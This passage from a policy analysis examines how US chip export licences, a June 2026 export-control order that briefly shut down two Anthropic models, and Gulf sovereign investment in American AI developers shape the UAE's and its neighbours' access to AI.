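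After the July rule, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a House Democrat, said it "smells like" a pay-to-play scheme, a suspicion the Senate Democrats had also raised. The Jerusalem Post, again citing the Journal, reported that the White House denied any conflict of interest. The Senate Democrats did not claim to have proved a scheme, and no court or agency has found wrongdoing.

The list of ten decisions is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because only three directly concern exports of AI chips. The end of the Diffusion Rule freed more than a hundred countries from caps, and Humain did as well as G42 in the November 2025 approval. Only the third, the May 2025 plan for 500,000 chips a year, favoured the UAE. But if Sheikh Tahnoon had paid for quick licences, he did not get them, because G42 waited six months after that plan for its first approval under the new administration, while American operators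 got theirs sooner.

The list ends in February 2026, before the July rule, in which BIS promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, the company that had used USD1. That promise is harder to explain without the USD1 connection. But MGX also invests heavily in American AI, so BIS may have been rewarding the matching investment it wanted from the UAE. Both explanations fit the published facts, and only records or testimony about how the promise came to be written could show which is right.

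Comparing the UAE with its neighbours does not settle the matter either. The comparison would work only if Saudi Arabia had no business with the president's family, but the American Security Project refers to alleged and confirmed deals between "Gulf leaders" and Trump family entities, and does not limit its concern to the UAE. Private influence could also have made officials more generous to a partner they already had public grounds to reward, and the dates cannot rule that out.

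### How much can three countries reveal?

By July 2026 the UAE had pledged the most money, given up the most to break with China, helped in the war, offered to sell G42 to Americans and done business with the president's family. Its neighbours had each done some of these things, so no two countries differ in only one respect. The evidence is strongest against the claims that the largest pledge gets the most chips and that G42's break with China produced the July upgrade. It also supports a link between the defence relationship and the Emirati state's new privileges. It cannot show how much, if anything, private dealings added, or whether G42 would have gained its exemption without the promise of American owners.

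Qatar's deal complicates the argument that military alignment wins better terms. When Commerce announced the 300,000 chips, it cited the $1.2 trillion partnership, Qatar's trade with the United States and a long history of economic and security cooperation, but did not mention the war. Qatar and the United States were also reported that day to have agreed a framework on critical minerals (Fitzgerald, *US deepens Gulf partnerships with Qatar critical minerals framework*, 2026). A Gulf state can evidently get a large number of chips through investment and economic alignment if it accepts licences and leaves two-thirds of the chips to American operators, though only the UAE has avoided the licences.

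Saudi Arabia fits the pattern worst. It pledged money, its national company, Humain, promised to leave China, and the crown prince had a successful visit to Washington. Yet by December 2026 Humain had a smaller published allowance than Qatar's national company. This may be partly because Humain was not ready for more. Just Security describes a May 2026 interview in which Humain's executives offered ambitious plans but few specifics, and the company's financing so far covers a small part of its target. Alternatively, Humain may hold unannounced licences.

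Hirschman's reasoning suggests why military help could achieve what money did not. During a war with Iran, the United States can find another rich chip buyer or investor more easily than it can find another willing partner across the Gulf from Iran. The UAE probably had this leverage for a few months, and it used the opportunity to ask for better terms.

That kind of leverage may not last, because Washington will need the UAE's help less when the war ends, while the UAE will still need new chips. Just Security expected Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to seek the same treatment, and thought the upgrade might not survive a change in regional relationships or in Washington's leadership. A country can also lose access without changing sides. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries because Lutnick had determined that they posed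 a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). If access depends on how Washington views a country as a partner, the UAE could lose it when that view changes, however much it has invested.

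## Can a government cut off the models as well as the chips?

The licences the Gulf states have bargained over since 2023 cover hardware. In June 2026 the US government used the same export rules to stop foreigners from using two American AI models, wherever they lived and whatever Country Group their country was in. The developer, Anthropic, could not separate foreign users from Americans in time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days.

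### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two models had the same underlying abilities, including unusual skill at finding security flaws in software, which can help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5 only to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure operators. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

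Officials soon feared that users could bypass those safeguards. The warning came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the warning to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about a day before the order (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic faced a ninety-minute ultimatum, according to press reports cited in Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*.

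Sacks called the weakness grave, but Anthropic said it was narrow and that other public models, including one from OpenAI, could already do what worried the officials. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. No independent body settled the question before the models went offline. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). By contrast, an ordinary application to ship chips to Abu Dhabi can go to three other departments for review.

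The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June (1:21 a.m. on Saturday in Abu Dhabi). It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. It took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours, Anthropic shut down a product that it said hundreds of millions of people could use. Its older Claude models stayed available.

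Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent a second letter that let listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day.

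Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with the government by letting federal authorities test its frontier models before release and assigning research staff to the government's security concerns. It said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common way to score the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

### A letter to one company

Most export controls apply to everyone who sells a listed product. BIS can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without a public proposal or comments, and the government does not publish it. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic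 "Export Controls Directive"*.

The letter to Anthropic became public only because Bloomberg obtained it and printed it on 16 June. It cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
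- A section of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second power fits the order badly because it concerns spies in a few named countries, while the letter applied even to a Canadian accountant. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that Commerce had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but they found no precedent for turning that worry into a licence requirement for every foreign person.

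Unlike the chip rules, the model order treated Polish and Saudi users alike. Users in the UAE would still have lost Fable 5 even if the country had already been in Group A:5. The order also made no exception for countries whose state funds own shares in Anthropic.

The letter's definition of a foreign person also affects G42's plan to become an American company. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the definition covers individuals who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. A G42 incorporated in Delaware would fall outside it, but most of its staff in Abu Dhabi and its Emirati customers would still be covered.

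If Commerce feared misuse, nationality was an odd place to draw the line, because the order covered a French hospital's security team but not an American criminal. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that officials wanted the models withdrawn for everybody and used the only tool available. Export law covers transfers to foreigners and offers no obvious way to stop an American from using an American product at home. To use emergency economic powers, the president would have had to declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad, and no American agency has a general power to recall AI software.

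This explanation is persuasive about motive, since the administration reportedly first asked for a complete withdrawal, but it is less comforting to foreign customers. If the law lets officials act quickly against foreign users but not domestic ones, foreigners will bear the risk whenever officials are in a hurry, even if no one means them harm. Between 26 and 30 June, the partners that had regained access to Mythos 5 were American organisations.

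### Is using a model an export?

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things an export control might cover, each with a different legal case: the weights, the answers the model produces, and access to the running model.

Weights are the easiest to fit into the EAR, because sending them abroad resembles sending a blueprint. Giving them to a foreign engineer in California can also count as an export, because one rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had controlled the export of some weights, though BIS had stopped enforcing it. But Anthropic's customers use the model over the internet and never receive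 the weights.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that authority.

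The government could reply that enough access to a model might amount to taking the technology itself, since a rival laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the answers (distillation). The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing, because BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. The essay also compares models with ordinary programs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from the version of a program that a computer runs to something like the original code, yet the EAR do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

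Another theory is that export controls could apply to a model's answers. If a model produced information necessary to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for a cyberattack, that information could itself be controlled technology. Partly for this reason, Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. The letter weakened the theory because Commerce named the two models without saying which answers it wanted to control or which controlled items those answers would help anyone build.

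The order therefore looks fairly sound as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights, but doubtful as applied to ordinary customers, who made up nearly all of those affected.

No court has ruled on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's platform depended on Fable 5, which Legion said it had a contractual right to use. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable. It argued that no law authorised the order, and that Congress must clearly authorise a step of such importance. The Supreme Court applied that principle in February, when it struck down the administration's emergency tariffs.

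Legion dropped the case once access returned. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The lawyer represented the plaintiff and so was not a neutral source, but the dismissal does leave the next customer as exposed as Legion was. A contract with the developer offers little protection, because the developer has to obey the government first, and a cut-off of two or three weeks can end before a judge rules.

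### Losing a model and losing chips

Washington can use the same kind of letter against a shipment of chips or a hosted model (one that runs on the seller's servers), but the buyer's losses build up very differently in the two cases.

Suppose two Emirati software companies each earn $100,000 a day. The first runs its service on Fable 5. When Anthropic switches the model off, the company turns to a weaker one and earns $80,000. The second company runs an open-weight model on Nvidia chips that it owns, and BIS refuses to let it buy more. On the day of the refusal it loses nothing. Its rivals' machines keep improving, however. If chips double in efficiency every two years, as assumed earlier, and the company's earnings shrink in proportion as it falls behind, then after *t* years it earns:

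$100,000 × 2^(−t/2) a day

After 18 days, the first company has lost $360,000 and the second about $15,000. The second company's daily loss takes nearly eight months to reach $20,000, but it is $50,000 by the end of two years. A short interruption is therefore much worse for the customer of a hosted model, while a long one may be worse for the owner of the chips, especially if other developers soon offer a model as good as the lost one.

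| | Hosted model | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| When does the buyer feel the loss? | Within hours | Over months and years |
| What does it keep? | Its data, its own software and past answers | Working machines |
| How much notice does it get? | None in June 2026 | None if BIS sends a letter; four days for the November 2026 rule |
| How quickly can supply resume? | One day after the controls ended | Weeks or more: Humain's first shipment came 40 days after approval |
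| Who else loses access? | Everyone, in June 2026 | Usually nobody, and other buyers may get the chips |

Owning chips would not have kept Fable 5 running for an Emirati company, because Anthropic had not released the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers of open-weight models lose control of the weights once they publish them. A government can still try to stop the next version from being published, but it cannot easily retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

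The June order was also a clumsy way to put pressure on a particular country, because it hurt American companies and Anthropic's shareholders as well. By contrast, BIS can refuse a chip shipment to Abu Dhabi without depriving American buyers of chips.

That protection may be temporary. Anthropic shut everyone out because it had to immediately identify the foreigners among its American users. An order naming one country's customers or a list of companies would be easier to carry out, and Lutnick's second letter showed that Commerce and Anthropic could sort access by organisation within two weeks. They used the list to let American partners in, but the same method could keep particular foreign customers out. No such order is publicly known.

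### Requests in place of orders

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, its newest series of models, to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch, but government officials, who had been shown the models beforehand, asked it to start with partners whose participation it had disclosed to them. The company agreed but did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

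When a developer delays a release, a foreign customer keeps what it already has but must wait for the new model, and may not know how long or why. In this case the first users were a small set of American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

Officially, the government has no power to approve models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it should not be read as creating a licence requirement. It applies to "covered frontier models" but doesn't define the term, as Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* noted. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after the order.

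Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the administration had nonetheless declined to hand over key documents.

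In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that several steps together created a licensing system in all but name. The government punished one developer with export controls, the next developer accepted a limited launch, and officials then decided when the public could have the model. After June, a developer that receives a "voluntary" request knows it may be punished if it refuses. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is usually friendlier to the technology industry, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

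Conner is right about the pressure, but it is harder to say whether it amounts to a lasting system. The public evidence is one order and one delayed launch, both within a month, while officials were still working out the process. A developer might now give the government its 30 days and release the model on schedule, which would make the framework more like a safety inspection than a licence. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government has not published the rules.

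For a foreign buyer, an unpublished system for models is in some ways worse than chip licensing. A chip supplier can apply for a licence that names the buyer, but a buyer waiting for a model has nothing to apply for, no deadline to rely on and no part in the talks between the developer and the government. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Since July an Emirati ministry has been able to buy as many Nvidia chips as it likes without a licence, but it cannot find out from any published rule when it may use the next American model.

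### Could it happen again?

There are good reasons to treat the shutdown as a one-off. It was short, and both sides wanted it to be. Rozenshtein pointed out that a prolonged ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. No second such order is publicly known, although these letters are confidential. Anthropic has since agreed to earlier testing, so officials should hear of a weakness before hundreds of millions of people can use the model.

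The order also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Some observers saw the June order as further punishment, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Others thought Anthropic had provoked it by describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. On either view, a developer with better relations in Washington and more modest publicity would be less likely to face such an order.

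This is only limited comfort to a customer in Riyadh or Warsaw. If the quarrel was the cause, companies all over the world lost a product because of an American dispute they had no part in. They could buy from a developer on better terms with the administration, but those terms can change, as they did for Anthropic.

Those who see a precedent care more about the tool officials used than about why they acted. *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, in Tech Policy Press, stresses that the Commerce Department applied rules designed for separate transfers between two parties to a service that runs continuously. Mayer Brown's lawyers warn that the same reasoning could reach any AI product offered over the internet, particularly tools that find security flaws. The department withdrew the order without a court ruling or new law that would prevent another one.

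The precedent seems the more important of the two points, though it is probably more likely to matter through delayed releases than through another worldwide shutdown. Holding back a new model for a few weeks, or releasing it first to American partners, does the United States much less harm than a shutdown, and testing before release gives officials a regular opportunity to ask for either. Foreign customers lose little if they wait twelve days for each new model. But if they wait several months while American competitors are already using it, they will always be working with the previous generation, even without a formal cutoff.

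As with chips, the main restraint on Washington is the risk of driving customers away. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict limits on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to find other suppliers, even inferior ones. Rasser thinks models are especially exposed to this risk because Chinese ones are cheaper and nearly as capable. Several European politicians responded to the June order by calling for technology of their own. American officials therefore have a strong reason to avoid another sudden shutdown, but a weaker one to avoid short delays, since few customers would rebuild their systems around a different model to avoid a two-week wait.

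## Does investing in America and its AI companies buy a say over access?

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion from investors including Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar's QIA. Fifteen days later the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from the company's two newest models, and the UAE and Qatar lost access along with other countries. The funds kept their shares, which have since risen sharply in value. Gulf investment has earned some goodwill in Washington, but there is no public case of a Gulf shareholding preventing a supply from being cut off.

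### What the Gulf funds own

MGX owns shares in three competing American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). QIA has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain in xAI. Anthropic had at first refused money from the region on national security and moral grounds.

Two stock market listings have put public prices on some of these holdings. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed in June. Humain had paid $3 billion for xAI shares shortly before the purchase, and these became SpaceX shares, according to its statement on Zawya. Bloomberg estimates cited by EnterpriseAM put Humain's stake at 0.24% of the merged company, down from 1.2% of xAI, so its share of the company that makes the models fell by four-fifths. SpaceX listed at $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic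 IPO Preview* (2026), which made the stake worth about $4 billion, a gain on paper of roughly a third.

Anthropic listed on 19 November. An MGX spokesperson put the fund's paper gain at about $20 billion at that day's closing price of $97.17, as Varghese reports. That would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors if one leaves out the founders and strategic partners, according to 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026). MGX has not published the size of its stake, but the gain allows a rough estimate:

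value of stake = paper gain ÷ (1 − average purchase price ÷ current price)

The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at that close. Investors in its February round paid about a quarter of the November price, allowing for new shares issued since. If MGX paid the same on average, its stake was worth about $27 billion, or 1.5% of the company. If MGX bought everything in May, at about 60% of the November price, its stake was worth $50 billion, or nearly 3%. MGX bought some shares before February and some in the listing itself, so its stake was probably between 1% and 3%.

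| Investor | Developer | Known size | Effect of a listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Anthropic | About $20 billion of paper gains; perhaps 1–3% of the company | Public price since November 2026 |
| MGX | OpenAI | Undisclosed; co-led a $122 billion round in March 2026 | None yet; listing expected in 2027 |
| MGX | xAI | Undisclosed; joined a $20 billion round in January 2026 | Presumably now SpaceX shares |
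| QIA | Anthropic | Undisclosed; invested again in May 2026 | Public price since November 2026 |
| QIA | xAI | Undisclosed | Presumably now SpaceX shares |
| Humain | xAI | $3 billion paid | 0.24% of SpaceX, worth about $4 billion at listing |

The rounds in the table come from Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports QIA's second investment, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the expected date for OpenAI.

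### How much of the money is new?

The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The data firm Global SWF estimated in 2024 that Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds managed about $1.7 trillion worldwide, so the pledge would take most of that if all of it were new money.

The pledge is easier to meet if reinvested money counts. A fund that sells a Texas pipeline for $2 billion and buys an American data centre for the same price has invested $2 billion in America without bringing in any new money. Neither government has published a rule for what counts toward the pledge.

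Much of the money was already in the United States. Mubadala, which helped to found MGX, has 44% of its portfolio there, and more than 80 direct investments (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests*). That share of the $327 billion Mubadala reported managing at the end of 2024 is about $144 billion. The White House's figure for the UAE's total direct investment in the United States in 2023 was $35 billion. The two are hard to compare because American statistics on direct investment count only stakes of 10% or more in a business, which would exclude MGX's shares in Anthropic.

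Some of the money that MGX's $49 billion fund brings to America may be American. Dina notes that Abu Dhabi had never before relied on outside investors for such a fund. Nagraj (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* that the fund drew interest from North America, Asia, Europe and the Gulf. When an American pension fund puts money into MGX and MGX buys shares in OpenAI, Abu Dhabi chooses the investment but the capital never leaves the United States. The size of the outside investors' share is not public.

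Who receives the payment also matters. When MGX joins a funding round, the developer gets cash it can spend on chips. When MGX and its partners bought the American company Aligned Data Centers, most of the price went to the previous owners. The $5 billion they have since committed to expanding the business is a better measure of what they are adding to American capacity.

### Why the dependence might be mutual

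Even so, American developers need outside capital on a scale few investors can provide. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. A state fund can invest billions, wait years for a return and invest again in the next round. MGX has added to its original OpenAI investment five times.

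The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic. WIRED reported in July 2025 that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without Gulf capital. He also warned that even investors with no formal rights could gain some soft power from the prospect of their investing in future rounds.

A large investor also gets information. Before a company goes public, the leading investors in a funding round normally see its forecasts and spending plans, and their executives get to know the company's. A government fund that knows how much capacity a developer intends to build, and where, can offer it a site in Abu Dhabi at the right moment.

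American officials who hope for $140 billion a year also have a reason to avoid quarrels with the country that promised it. That may be partly why BIS wrote favourably about MGX in the July 2026 rule.

The argument that investment buys a say over access is serious, but its weak point is that, in Hirschman's terms, an investor has leverage only if the other side would find the money hard to replace.

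### Could the developers manage without Gulf money?

Gulf investors probably supplied less than a tenth of the $237 billion that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI raised in the first half of 2026 in rounds that MGX joined or co-led. MGX's entire first fund would have covered 21% of that total, but the fund has invested in 14 companies, some of which build data centres or design drugs. The 21% is not a strict limit, because MGX may also have used money from outside the fund, and QIA and Humain invested too.

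The share varies considerably between companies. Humain alone supplied 15% of xAI's $20 billion January round, and MGX and QIA added undisclosed sums. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) cited sources who expected MGX to put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into Anthropic's February round. The round came to $30 billion, so even $900 million would have been 3%. MGX was a co-lead investor, a title that suggests a larger share. Fortune (2026) reported that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the American firm Coatue led the round and that dozens of others took part.

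AI companies had plenty of other money available in 2026. They raised $416.6 billion in the first six months, according to Ya Libnan. That is about $16 billion a week, or the equivalent of MGX's whole fund every three weeks.

Anthropic's listing made Gulf money even easier to replace. The company and some existing shareholders sold $93.5 billion of shares to the public, and seven technology companies, none of them from the Gulf, bought another $26 billion privately (Anthropic (2026)). Orders for the public offering came to nearly seven times the shares on sale, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, Varghese's newspaper. Investors often order more than they expect to get, so the real demand was smaller, but it could easily have covered whatever MGX bought. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, enough to pay the coming year's computing commitments and have $46 billion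 left, before counting revenue or other costs.

MGX could instead threaten to sell its shares, but it would be selling to other investors, and Anthropic would keep every dollar it had already raised. The sale might lower the share price, which would make Anthropic's next fundraising more expensive and its employees' shares less valuable. That would hurt Anthropic, but MGX would suffer first and could make the threat only once.

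At present, AI developers have many other investors and chip sellers have many other buyers, which weakens the Gulf's bargaining position. If public investors lost interest in AI, a fund willing to invest $10 billion would be hard to replace, and Amodei's worry about soft power would become pressing again. Chip sellers would probably be short of customers at the same time, which would also help Gulf buyers.

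### What a small shareholder can demand

A shareholder in an American company can vote, collect any dividend, sell its shares, ask to inspect certain records and sue directors who breach their duties. None of these rights entitles the shareholder to buy the company's product or to keep access to it when the government orders a shutdown.

Anthropic's shareholders have less power than most. The seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, and ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, elects the other four. Anthropic warned in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".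 Their votes would count mainly if the founders could not agree among themselves, because the founders' share then follows the ordinary shareholders' vote. MGX has perhaps 1% or 2% of the total vote.

Amazon and Google own far more of Anthropic, 14.6% and 13.4% after the listing, and still matter to the company even though they have no general vote. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Suppliers' contracts can also determine when Anthropic may draw on promised financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, though Zinner cautions that no supplier is known to have used these rights to pressure the company. A Gulf fund that wanted influence would do better to seek a contract like Amazon's by becoming the landlord or electricity supplier of a data centre that the developer could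 not quickly leave.

MGX's stake in Anthropic is worth many times the $1.5 billion that Microsoft put into G42, yet only Microsoft got a board seat. Microsoft had technology that G42 could not get elsewhere, so it could ask for more than a financial return.

Anthropic's listing has probably also reduced the private information MGX receives. American securities rules generally forbid a listed company to give important unpublished information to favoured shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential, and those who agree usually cannot trade on it. MGX must now learn most of what it knows about Anthropic's finances when everyone else does. It may still learn more than the public about OpenAI, which has not listed.

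### Why a larger stake would not solve the problem

A Gulf fund with enough money could try to buy more than 1–3% and ask for a board seat. It would then face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments that checks foreign investments for national security risks. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it or order the investor to sell.

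The committee used to look only at deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. In 2018 Congress extended its reach to some much smaller investments in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A small stake in such a company can now fall under review if the investor also gets any of the following:

- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings or nominate a member
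- access to important technical information that is not public
- a part in decisions about the technology, beyond voting its shares

These are roughly the rights an investor would need to influence who gets access to a model. A fund can usually invest without much trouble if it gives them up, but insisting on them invites a review by the government it wants protection from. Technical access may also need an export licence.

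The US government can force foreign investors to undo even small investments. Prosperity7, a venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco, led a $25 million funding round in 2022 for Rain AI, a Californian start-up designing AI chips. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. The sum was trivial for Aramco, but the technology worried the committee.

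Washington has since become more welcoming. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a faster review for investors from partner countries, on condition that they keep their distance from China and other adversaries. But CFIUS can still review those investors' deals, and chip licences carry a similar condition on China. An Abu Dhabi fund that invested in the hope of escaping American demands would therefore still face that one.

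### Did Washington spare the investors?

Owning shares in Anthropic did not exempt its Gulf investors from the June 2026 model order. Their countries had to wait for general access to return.

The episode shows that a shareholding gives no automatic protection, but it is weak evidence about whether Sheikh Tahnoon could have negotiated something if the ban had lasted a year. Officials wrote the order in a hurry, it was soon over, and MGX may not have asked for an exemption. No one in Washington seems to have been trying to punish the UAE.

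The administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic is better evidence of whether powerful investors deter officials from harming a company. Amazon, Google and several sovereign wealth funds had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, but President Trump still told federal agencies to drop its models, and the Pentagon still declared it a supply chain risk. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon's designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind. Anthropic got that protection as an American company with a legal claim, and its foreign shareholders benefited only because they owned part of it.

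Investment helped the UAE secure its chip approvals in late 2025, but officials were rewarding money still to come. The shares MGX already owned gave officials no similar reason to grant approvals, because the developers already had the cash.

### Assets that Washington can freeze

Federal law also allows the president to freeze a foreign state's investments in the United States if he declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The state would still own them but could not sell them, move them or spend the income without permission. The same law generally allows the president to confiscate them only when the United States is attacked or engaged in armed hostilities.

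Libya is the closest precedent because its frozen assets included a sovereign wealth fund. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and the United States lifted most sanctions the next year. The fund, the Libyan Investment Authority, was founded in 2006, and Western banks competed for its business. On 25 February 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters, President Obama froze the Libyan government's assets. Within three days American banks had blocked at least $30 billion. The United Nations Security Council ordered a wider freeze in March.

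After Gaddafi's fall, the United Nations and the United States released the Libyan central bank's money in December 2011, but the investment authority's foreign holdings stayed frozen while rival Libyan factions fought over who represented the state. In January 2025 the Security Council was still deciding how the authority might reinvest its idle cash.

The UAE, a stable country and American defence partner, is in a very different position, and a freeze is unlikely in the near future. But friendly relations can end faster than a fund can sell private shares. Iran was one of America's main allies in the Gulf until its revolution in February 1979. President Carter froze Iranian assets that November, ten days after militants took American diplomats hostage.

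In the earlier example of Richland and Chipland, Richland's $900 billion of savings played no part in its bargaining over chips. Suppose it now keeps 40% of them in Chipland and earns 5% a year. Chipland gains a second and larger threat, because it could freeze those savings. That would put $18 billion of annual income out of Richland's reach, three times the $6 billion Richland would lose if Chipland stopped selling it chips.

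Using this power would hurt Chipland, because other governments would start moving their own savings elsewhere. Gulf states also have some leverage. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted that it might sell some European government bonds if the G7 countries confiscated Russia's frozen reserves of about $300 billion. The Saudi finance ministry denied making threats. The G7 used only the income from the reserves, but European governments had their own legal and financial objections to confiscation, so it is unclear how much the hint mattered. The bonds gave Saudi Arabia leverage because governments must keep borrowing. Threatening to sell a stake in an AI developer would carry less weight, because a company that has just raised $117 billion can worry less about one seller.

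This restraint makes a freeze much rarer than a licence refusal. A freeze would probably come only in a severe breach between the two governments, which would also stop the supply of chips and models. A Gulf state could not then sell its American shares to pay for a substitute just when it needed one.

### What the shares do provide

The shares have done very well as an investment, and they could ease the Gulf states' oldest economic worry, their dependence on oil. If AI becomes as valuable as its developers hope, a country that owns part of those companies will receive income to replace some of its oil revenue. If the developers raise their prices, Emirati customers will pay more, but MGX will get a little of that money back. Owning shares in three rivals also means that Abu Dhabi doesn't have to guess which one will win. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion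 AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX wants to manage more than $100 billion.

Wealth held abroad is also safer from a war at home. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States froze Kuwaiti assets to keep Iraq from taking them, and Kuwait's foreign investments supported its government in exile. Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf this year give the three monarchies good reason to hold some of their AI wealth on another continent.

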